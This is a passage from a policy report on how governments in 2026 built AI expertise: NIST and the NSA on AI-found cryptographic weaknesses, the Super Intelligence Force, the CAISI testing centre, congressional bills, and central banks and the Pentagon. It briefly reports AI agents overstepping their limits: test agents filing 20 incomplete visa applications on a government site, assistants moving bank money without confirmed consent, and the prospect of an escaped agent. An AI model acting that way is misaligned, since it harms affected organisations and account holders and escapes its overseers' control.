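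On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It did not say who made the assessment or how. NIST does have suitable staff. One of its mathematicians, Dustin Moody, was leading the standards project when the agency released the new standards, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. Its cryptographers may well have reached their conclusion before CIRG published, since the government had the drafts. But an outsider cannot tell whether NIST checked the results independently or mainly agreed with the review group.

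### The discoveries that stayed secret

On 2 December, the day before NIST's statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately told the government about more worrying discoveries, which affect encryption already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic and were separate from the lattice papers.

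The agencies did not publish the discoveries, so outside experts had to guess. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He thought RSA might still do as a stopgap, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

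A hospital that uses RSA would have good reason to start replacing it at once on Prince's advice, and somewhat less reason on Valsorda's. NIST's statement did not help it choose. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST had named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He called the NSA the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it, and wrote that the outside experts who knew more had, as he understood it, promised to keep quiet.

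Britain's experts were a little more open. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He said 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. He also thought Britain's existing timetable was sufficient, with the highest-priority services moving by 2031 and everything else by 2035.

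NIST, by contrast, promised to retire the older standards sooner than planned but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Both countries' agencies agreed that the threat was not immediate, but they seem to have differed on how much faster everyone should move, and nobody outside the agencies could say which was right. Moving too slowly leaves data exposed, including data that spies have already collected and plan to decrypt later, but rushing can take down important systems, which was Soghoian's main worry.

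The NSA's role raises a further difficulty because the agency both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it can have a reason to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and points out that only people with access to classified information could say. This is a version of the problem Gilligan and Krehbiel studied, in which an informed adviser has its own aims. Members of Congress could not resolve it themselves. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that on 30 November, hours before Anthropic published, two House Democrats had asked a Republican committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with the two companies and three agencies.

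### Why encryption was easier to judge

| Episode | How officials learned of it | Who could judge it | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | From Anthropic, around the launch | The UK AI Security Institute, which tested it | Access: the Treasury and the Fed did not have the model |
| Medicare portal, June | Notice about three months later | The portal's security staff, had they known | Learning of the event |
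| Hugging Face attack, disclosed in July | OpenAI's disclosure | Whoever could obtain both companies' records | Access to the records |
| Lattice papers, November | Drafts two weeks before publication | Government and outside cryptographers | It largely held, though NIST explained little |

The government's long-standing experts deserve only part of the credit for the good result on the lattice papers. The outside group published first and gave far more detail, so the public would have had a sound answer on 30 November even if NIST had said nothing. NIST had been working on post-quantum standards since about 2016, and the NSA employs many mathematicians, whereas neither the Fed nor the Treasury had comparable expertise in AI models.

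The same agencies, with the same staff, dealt with the public proofs and the secret discoveries in the same week, so their handling of the two can be compared. Outsiders could use the public proofs to explain the attack, estimate its cost and correct the rumours. On the secret findings, well-informed people contradicted one another, even about a method as common as RSA. Without published evidence, in-house experts evidently could not give a clear public answer, or were not free to. The comparison is imperfect, since the companies presumably withheld the more dangerous results, and the agencies may have judged those well in private.

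Publication alone was not enough. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a formally verified proof does not settle what a result means for security. Somebody still had to work out how hard the attack would be at the sizes people actually use, and few people can do that. The researchers who could were available partly because NIST had run a six-year open competition, in which cryptographers proposed schemes and attacked one another's, before choosing four algorithms in 2022.

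NIST's public forum had already proved useful in July, when Anthropic used Mythos to find a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was reviewing. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic described the research in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and, according to The Hacker News (2026), announced it on the forum the same day. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. Nobody had to find the right official or arrange a meeting, because NIST had set up a forum for such results that the people affected would read.

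The two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. NIST's staff probably contributed more through the competition and the forum years earlier than through the short statement they may have helped write in December. They had also prepared alternatives that officials could have used if the lattice attack had worked. To avoid depending only on lattices, NIST had based one of the 2024 signature standards on different mathematics and chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC.

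The decision was also easy because CIRG recommended continuing with a change that was already government policy. In June the White House budget office had told agencies to give their most valuable systems post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030, so nobody had to find a new legal power or confront a company. The chain might have looked much weaker if the experts had concluded that everyone should stop using ML-KEM within a week.

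One reason a hacking model is harder to judge than a proof, which is the same for everyone who reads it, is that the model's abilities depend on the tools it has, the time it gets and the skill of the person directing it. Hiring cannot change that, but parts of the cryptographers' arrangement could still be used. A government could agree with developers on a fixed set of simulated networks, publish what each one does and does not test, and give reviewers two weeks with a model before release. The British institute already has the networks. The American bank supervisors did not have access to the model in April, or the two weeks to review it.

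## Should AI specialists sit in the White House or in an independent agency?

A White House adviser can reach the president within minutes, but the president can also overrule the adviser, dismiss them, or make clear which findings would be unwelcome. Specialists in a separate agency find it easier to publish what they learn, and their records and methods outlast a president. But they may not be present when the president decides. In 2026 the Trump administration had both kinds of AI group: the Super Intelligence Force close to the president, and CAISSI's testers in the Commerce Department. Both were short of people or authority.

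### Being heard and being free to disagree

Richard Nixon inherited a White House committee of eminent scientists who had excellent access to the president. In 1970 one of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted to subsidise. The testimony worsened Nixon's relations with the committee, though it was only one of several quarrels between them. In 1973 he abolished the committee and the office that supported it. Congress created the present science office by law in 1976, so a president can still neglect it but would need Congress to abolish it.

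During the pandemic, Anthony Fauci ran an institute at the National Institutes of Health, an agency outside the White House, and had civil service protection, so he kept his job while contradicting President Trump in public. But Trump stopped listening to him.

CAISI has less protection than Fauci did. It is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary, and the president can dismiss the secretary at will, though ABC News describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Congress let presidents remove the leaders of some other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), only for cause, a restriction Trump has fought in court.

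### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News. The Force had no statutory authority, no budget and no fixed place in government, wrote Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its influence therefore comes from its leaders' other jobs and their access to the president. Mint gives their backgrounds:

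- Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence. He studied engineering and then law, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and later became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC. He is a lawyer who worked for Senator Mitch McConnell and was solicitor general of Virginia.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017.
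- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. He was previously a managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he had helped build since 2009.

All four have law degrees, and none of these biographies includes experience of researching or testing AI. They know a lot about regulation, prosecution and investment, and Kupor's office could make it easier to hire specialists. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the group's advice will be heard. But the White House has not announced any technical staff for it. Without a budget, the Force would probably have to borrow them from its members' agencies. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon both have some.

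Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027 and is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Four months is a short time for busy officials to cover all that. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science council for a separate report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses; and model control and accountability.

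The council's members include Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Kupor's former firm, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Barack Obama's council also included an industry executive, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google. But decisions about how much control AI companies should accept directly affect the value of the current members' businesses, so the Force will need someone of its own who can distinguish the council's technical judgement from its preferences.

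The Force has made more progress on incidents. It agreed to develop ways for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other failures, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, though the White House said it did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering making such reports compulsory. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems (MeriTalk, 2026). If so, the director of national intelligence got a response by asking, where an agency might have needed a subpoena. However, the applications dated from May to August, and the only account of the government's reaction is Clayton's.

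Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he told CNBC, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results. Officials would need evaluators to do this, and most of the government's civilian evaluators work at CAISI.

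Putting powerful officials in one group could also make companies less willing to share information. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the Force wants candid warnings from, and a company lawyer might reasonably advise saying no more than necessary. American pilots were similarly wary of confessing mistakes to the aviation regulator, which could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting their confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf. CAISSI could do the same for AI if companies trusted it not to pass everything on. They have some reason for doubt. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), in June CAISSI's parent department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

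Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Trump created it with a social media post and could end it the same way. But some of its work may survive in the departments. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general saying that the new task force will work with Clayton.

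### CAISSI's year

CAISI had two directors in 2026, and both had left by the end of July. Collin Burns got the job in April and lost it within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising the new director had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, so its suspicion is understandable. But that same month, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned banks about Anthropic's new hacking model, and few people outside the company could have known more than Burns about how it builds and tests its models.

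Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over CAISSI about a week after the Post's report and resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run NIST. In November CAISSI still had no permanent director.

A centre of this kind needs someone who can insist to a cabinet secretary that a test result matters. An acting director can do that, but Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and everyone knows a successor may change course.

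By August the centre had stopped publishing its test reports. In November, two former officials revealed to the Associated Press the request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Both could happen, because a president has more reason to control officials who are more useful. The reports stopped at least two months before the new arrangement became public and may have stopped for some other reason, which weakens the critics' case a little. But this is only slightly reassuring, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

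The informality is a problem under either reading. If a director formally sends a draft to the White House and it comes back changed, an inspector or a congressional committee can compare the two versions, but they have nothing to compare if someone suggests by phone that a finding is "not quite ready."

An agency inside a cabinet department can still publish its findings. The federal road-safety agency is part of the Transportation Department and is led by a political appointee, yet it crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Drivers expect the ratings and carmakers advertise good ones, so a transportation secretary who suppressed them would quickly face questions. CAISSI had not built a similar audience by the time its reports stopped.

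The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Obernolte that the centre could use more resources.

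The CNAS proposal of $59.2 million lies between the two figures. Even Obernolte's $100 million would be small compared with what a single developer spends on a frontier model, but a centre that has lost two directors could not spend ten times its budget well in the first year. A stable commitment to increase its funding over time would help more than one large grant.

A law would make CAISSI harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee the centre's size. The Office of Financial Research was set up by law, and the Treasury still shrank it.

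### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would therefore put the main work outside the White House, but under a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

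Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have to persuade the regulator that a particular model was dangerous. If their finding was weak or late, the company could presumably go ahead.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Companies would then have a strong reason to give evaluators whatever they asked for. But if the agency had only a few evaluators, models would queue, and companies would soon ask the White House to speed up the reviews. At present a company can disregard an unwelcome CAISSI result, so it has little reason to attack the people who produced it. If a finding could delay a product worth billions, the industry would care far more about who runs the agency.

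The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see unannounced models that a company uses internally, and might hear about an escaped agent the same day. That would help the government learn of an event and gain access, the two steps that failed most often in the emergencies of 2026.

An evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers every day may come to see problems as they do. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine it, and he found that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks where they worked. The American nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would also need staff outside the company to question the resident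 evaluators' reports.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it. If it passed in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the government would still depend on voluntary access.

### Testing in an agency, explaining in the White House

A government could leave the testing to an agency and hire a small White House team, perhaps half a dozen people, to explain the results to the president without repeating the tests. The team would know what "level 3" means, which department has authority over water plants, and which agency staff to call in an emergency.

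An example with invented numbers shows what this design depends on. Suppose that the testers correctly identify 90 out of every 100 dangerous models.

- If they work in an agency and nobody in the White House can explain their findings, perhaps half the warnings reach the president in time, which makes 45.
- If they work in the White House, every warning arrives, but they tone down a third of them under pressure. The president gets 60 clear warnings.
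- If the agency tests in secret and a White House team passes on the results, the team can tone down a third just as easily, and the president again gets 60.
- If the agency also publishes its results, anyone can compare the two versions. Should that cut the toning down to one warning in ten, the president gets 81.

On these numbers, dividing the work between the White House and an agency is better than putting everyone in the White House only if the agency publishes. CAISSI not publishing is therefore a bigger obstacle to this division than its informal link with the White House, since the two would need some link anyway.

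Some findings have to stay secret. A full report on how a model breaks into hospital networks would help attackers, and a test on nuclear weapons may involve classified facts. The agency could still publish which model it tested, what kind of danger it looked for, how serious the result was and when it told the White House. Congressional committees could receive the rest on the same day as the president's staff. If a published warning is wrong, the company and outside researchers have a chance to say so.

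American intelligence already works somewhat like this. Analysts in separate agencies write the assessments, and briefers take them to the president. A 2004 law requires the director of national intelligence to name someone who can look into complaints of political pressure on analysis. Clayton now has that duty, and Congress could give CAISSI's evaluators a similar person to go to. The system has had serious failures, including the assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, so the safeguard is worth having but should not be trusted too much.

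The government has started to build a second testing operation at the NSA. In a June executive order, Trump asked leading developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA runs classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) presents it mainly as a cybersecurity measure, and the NSA is a sensible choice for that because it has secure computers and people who understand hacking. But the agency can publish very little. If it became the main tester, the White House would get its results quickly, and almost nobody else could check how the president's staff used them.

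No arrangement can make a president listen, and one who dislikes the agency's findings could fill the White House team with the AI equivalents of Scott Atlas. But the agency's reports would still help bank supervisors, state governors and water plant managers, who also have to decide what to do about a new model and can't call a White House adviser. In April, a short public account of what Anthropic's model could do to a well-defended network would have helped the Federal Reserve.

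## What AI expertise do central banks and defence departments need?

A government relies on its central bank in a financial panic and on its defence department in a military emergency. Both employ thousands of specialists, but few in AI. Central banks mainly hire economists, who can judge some effects of AI well and others hardly at all. The Pentagon has many people who buy and use AI, but apparently far fewer who can work out what somebody else's new model means for national security.

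A central bank has three kinds of AI work: supervising the banks that use AI, watching for risks to the whole financial system, and judging how AI affects jobs and prices.

### Supervising banks that use AI

Supervisors have long checked the mathematical models that banks use for decisions such as who gets a mortgage. They ask what data went into a model, whether its predictions came true, and whether anyone other than its builder has examined it. Economists do this well because a credit model resembles the statistics they learned as students.

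An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, is harder to check because its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and permissions, and can change when the developer updates the underlying model. At the European Central Bank's annual conference, the senior IMF official Tobias Adrian called loan decisions by agents "a little bit black box", according to Daily Sabah's *AI hopes, fears dominate central bankers' meeting in Portugal*. The three US federal bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their updated guidance on model risk in April 2026 and planned to ask separately how banks use them, Quartz (2026) reported. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

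If a bank's AI agent approves small business loans and 3 per cent of the borrowers default over a year, exactly as the bank forecast, an economist might be satisfied. An engineer could rerun 1,000 old applications with one irrelevant sentence added to each and find that 80 decisions change. The default rate would not reveal this weakness, and a fraudster who discovered the right sentence could use it many times.

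Banks also have to deal with AI agents that belong, or seem to belong, to their customers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that large banks were already seeing AI assistants try to move money and could not confirm that the account holder had agreed. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Barr wants strict authentication, explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what an agent can do. A supervisor needs a security engineer to test whether a bank's controls achieve this by trying to get round them.

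Supervisors can't rely solely on banks' own risk departments for AI expertise. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that risk departments at the regulated firms taking part were cautious about AI, possibly because of a shortage of AI skills.

### Risks to the whole financial system

Some AI risks can't be seen by examining one bank at a time. Ten banks might buy fraud-detection software from ten different suppliers, seven of which built their products on the same AI model. If that model fails, seven banks lose their fraud checks at once. An economist knows why such concentration is dangerous, but tracing and assessing it takes someone who understands how the software fits together and how long a bank would need to replace the model.

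Assessing AI-driven trading requires people who can simulate many agents at once. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, compared two kinds of AI in simulated financial decisions. Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions work best, coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. A forecaster who treats all AI trading alike would therefore miss important differences. Because these results come from a simulation, they don't show how often either pattern would appear in a real market.

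Barr also warned of bank runs that develop within minutes. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day, but people still had to order those transfers. AI agents that watch for signs of trouble could move deposits without waiting for the depositors' instructions. A supervisor would have to know beforehand which agents customers use and whether banks can slow them down.

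Dealing with cyberattacks takes another kind of specialist, who must have access to the newest models. The Fed lacked that access for months after it warned about Mythos.

Borrowing to build data centres is closer to what central banks already understand. Barr expects the seven largest AI companies to have more than $800 billion of balance-sheet debt by the end of 2026. Their off-balance-sheet obligations, such as long leases and guarantees on the resale value of equipment, exceed $3 trillion. Chipmakers and large cloud companies have also invested over $100 billion in AI laboratories and smaller cloud firms, which use the money to buy chips and computing from their investors. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that then buys $10 billion of its chips, the chipmaker reports strong sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Barr is less concerned about direct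 losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited.

Accountants and credit analysts can follow most of that, but some of the answers depend on the technology. Suppose a lender is still owed $400 million on chips that cost $900 million three years ago. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are now worth $450 million, which covers the loan. If better chips have already made them worthless, the lender has no collateral. Somebody who follows chip design could help the accountants choose between those assumptions.

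In the Fed's November survey for its financial stability report, 87 per cent of market contacts named AI as a salient risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A Fortune commentary, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026), argues that a central bank well equipped to understand the last crisis may not be equipped for the next one. The Fed's experience before 2008 supports this, since its economists discussed housing and mortgage securities without connecting them. It also suggests that a few engineers in a separate office would not help much unless they worked on the same questions as the economists.

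### Jobs and prices

Economists are the right people to lead on how AI affects inflation and jobs. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, had predicted in 2025 that AI would push inflation down by raising productivity. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson replied in January that the effect was "not solely downward pressure", as The Stanford Review noted. A machine-learning researcher has no special authority to settle that disagreement. The effects may also come slowly. In September Barr saw no material effect on the labour market yet but wanted governments and businesses to prepare, according to *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (Campbell, 2026).

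But an economic forecast needs an assumption about what AI will be able to do. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how "weak links", the steps that AI cannot speed up, hold back growth. If AI does 80 per cent of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 28 per cent as long, so a worker produces about 3.6 times as much. Even if AI did its share instantly, output would only be five times as high. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long the remaining fifth stays slow, and an economist could get that wrong by relying on last year's AI models. A handful of AI researchers who regularly brief the forecasters might be enough, whereas supervision needs people who can run tests.

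### Brunnermeier's warning at Jackson Hole

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier told central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026 that they might face a deeper problem than missing skills. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes "asymmetric understanding", in which an AI agent acts on a picture of the world that people cannot translate into their own concepts. This differs from the asymmetric information that economists are used to, where the seller of a used car may know that its brakes are bad while the buyer does not, but both know what bad brakes are. The AI agent, meanwhile, can learn how central bankers think from their speeches, minutes and past decisions.

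This would weaken a central bank in two ways. First, central banks learn from prices, because prices reflect what many investors know. If agents trade for reasons that nobody can reconstruct, the central bank learns less from a fall in bond prices. Human traders who do not understand the fall will hesitate to buy, so prices may fall further. Second, traders could set a trap by borrowing so much, in such a fragile pattern, that any rise in interest rates would cause a crisis. The central bank would then have little choice but to hold back. Brunnermeier compares this to a move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 match of the board game Go, which professional commentators took for a mistake and understood only later.

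His remedies include a slower market where people can still trade if the AI-driven one breaks down, and simple, strict rules that are harder to exploit than finely tuned ones. He also proposes a new stress test in which supervisors would assume that a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or suddenly disappears, and check whether banks could switch to a rival model or an older version. Ideally, he would have no AI model reach the public until the supervisor had a more capable one.

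Other central bankers were interested but less alarmed. Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) reported that Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, thought such papers could help discussion, but that she and others were concentrating on more immediate problems. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, Rajan pointed out that people and markets are already complicated, and asked whether AI would make the problem different in kind. He also noted that variety among AI systems makes it harder for them to coordinate. Brunnermeier calls the policy ideas speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

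Brunnermeier's argument implies that supervisors need fewer AI specialists if they rely on strict rules, since they can cap the size of an agent's trades without knowing why it makes them. But they would need engineers for the stress test, which would otherwise be guesswork. Human approval of large trades would also work poorly without expertise because, as Brunnermeier acknowledges, a person who can't understand a trade will approve it blindly. How much people can understand is partly an empirical question, and staff who test trading agents could measure it.

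### Whom the central banks have hired

Months before that speech, the economist Tyler Cowen argued in a 30 January interview that the Fed should concentrate on AI's systemic risk, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen on Kevin Warsh, precious metals as meme stocks* (2026). He wanted Warsh to ask what new dangers arise as financial firms build AI into their work, what capacity the Fed needs to oversee them, and whom it should hire. He thought the Fed should watch unemployment without panicking.

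Warsh's most visible AI appointments were to a task force on AI, productivity and jobs, the subject that Cowen considered less urgent. It is one of five task forces whose leaders the Fed named in July, with Fed staff to support them. AP's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) lists its leaders as the investor Marc Andreessen, Asha Sharma of Microsoft, and Jones, who is at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford. In *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (2026), Judge objected that Warsh's announcement did not mention financial stability.

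Senator Tina Smith asked why people likely to get richer from AI should lead the Fed's task force. Warsh replied that the Fed had outsourced some thinking but not the decision, which remained with him and 18 colleagues, according to FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026). Those 19 people do hold the legal power, but they may not be able to check a claim about what AI will do next. If they can't, they would be deferring to people with a stake in the answer. Andreessen also sits on the president's science council, so the White House and the central bank would hear some of the same advice.

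The Fed does have people working on financial risk, and Governor Barr told an audience in Milan that his speech there was his fourth in a year devoted entirely to AI (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). But in 2025 the Fed closed a specialist programme for supervising banks' work with crypto-assets and new financial technology, returning that supervision to ordinary supervisors, and planned to cut the supervision staff of its Washington board by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. It may also have trouble identifying gaps in its staff's skills. FedScoop reported that an earlier federal audit found the Fed and four other financial regulators had not regularly collected data on their staff's skills in financial technology.

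The Bank of England has more arrangements for learning about AI with other organisations. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The letter describes a regular survey of firms' use of AI, a consortium with industry, and simulations run with foreign counterparts to test whether trading agents would behave as a herd. It also describes close work with the AI Security Institute, which gives the Bank access to expert testers it does not have to employ. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes a forum the Bank started in July, where the most important British financial firms share what they learn from using frontier AI for cyber defence, alongside the National Cyber Security Centre.

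Progress on outside suppliers has been slower. The Treasury can designate a technology company as a "critical third party", which would let financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks. By April 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and the committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The Bank of England's job notices give some idea of the people it wants. *Senior manager, data science, ai & analytics team* advertised for someone to lead data engineers, data scientists and interface specialists who build tools for supervisors. *Senior Technical Specialist, Cyber Resilience Team* (2026) offered £108,800 to £122,000, which is good pay for the public sector but far below what leading AI companies offer. The notices don't show whom the Bank hired. Building a tool that summarises a bank's reports also takes different skills from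 testing the bank's own AI, although the same person may be able to learn both.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar mix. Its researchers study AI in markets, as the simulations by Anand and colleagues show, and its supervisors search bank documents with a text-analysis program called Athena. Both are useful, but neither means that the ECB could work out how a commercial bank's lending agent functions internally.

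### The danger of a wider remit

Central banks need public trust in their independence, and they can lose that trust by taking on subjects that people think belong to politicians. Cowen thinks they have already used up political capital on side issues such as green energy. The Fed joined an international network of central banks on climate risk in 2020 and left it in January 2025, saying that the network's work had moved beyond the Fed's legal mandate. The Government Accountability Office (2026) examined why American banking agencies had joined and withdrawn. The Fed might draw the same complaint if it hired a large AI department, especially if it began to comment on which models companies should release.

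Cowen uses this as a reason to keep the AI work narrow, not to avoid it. Central banks don't need to decide whether AI is good for society, but the Fed is already responsible for the consequences if an AI failure stops payments or drains a bank. Employment is also part of the Fed's legal mandate, so the jobs task force is hardly an overreach. The European Central Bank's main legal duty, by contrast, is stable prices.

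Staying out also hurts a central bank politically if the risk arrives anyway. Judge warns that AI is even less popular than Wall Street was in 2007, and that a bailout of both would probably destroy what remains of the Fed's independence. If a central bank spotted the borrowing early, it might not have to choose between a bailout and a panic.

### The Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces. Its first projects included mapping wildfires and predicting when helicopter parts would fail. The centre first reported to the department's chief information officer. Congress then had it report to the deputy secretary of defence, a much more powerful official, and gave it some authority to make its own purchases.

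In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with its chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The merger made sense because AI projects often fail for lack of usable data, and separate offices had been working on overlapping problems. In August 2025 the department reorganised again, placing the CDAO under Emil Michael, the technology chief who now also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force.

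Genasci Smith, Meyers and Sun (2025) argue in a Stanford study, *How Bureaucratic Shuffling in JAIC and CDAO Obscured the Real Challenges*, that these reorganisations hid the real difficulties of getting government to adopt AI. This could happen because reorganising does not itself provide better data, faster security approvals or more engineers, and it occupies the managers who would have to obtain them. It also lets each new leader announce a fresh start before anyone has judged the previous one.

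The office also lost nearly all the staff of its Defense Digital Service, who resigned in spring 2025. By January 2026 the CDAO had its fourth permanent chief in less than four years, after an acting head ran it for part of 2025. As at CAISSI, such turnover makes it harder for specialists to get a warning taken seriously.

### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army tried another way to get expertise. It commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier led research at OpenAI. They were to advise the army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

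The army already commissions doctors, lawyers and chaplains directly, and in 1942 it made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general to help run war production. Few executives at this level would leave their companies for a government salary, so part-time service may be the only way to recruit them. As officers, they also work inside the army's chain of command and can learn its problems better than a committee that meets four times a year.

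The objection is that they advise a customer of their own companies. Within days of the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. That August, the army announced an agreement under which it could buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years from Palantir, which was already a large defence contractor. The timing does not show that the commissions influenced either deal, since such contracts take months to arrange.

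A criminal law bars federal officers from taking part in particular matters in which they have a financial interest, and the army said it would keep the four away from business involving their employers. Those rules can stop an executive from choosing a supplier, but they do much less about general advice. An officer who sincerely tells the army to buy more commercial software and build less of its own helps a whole industry without mentioning any company.

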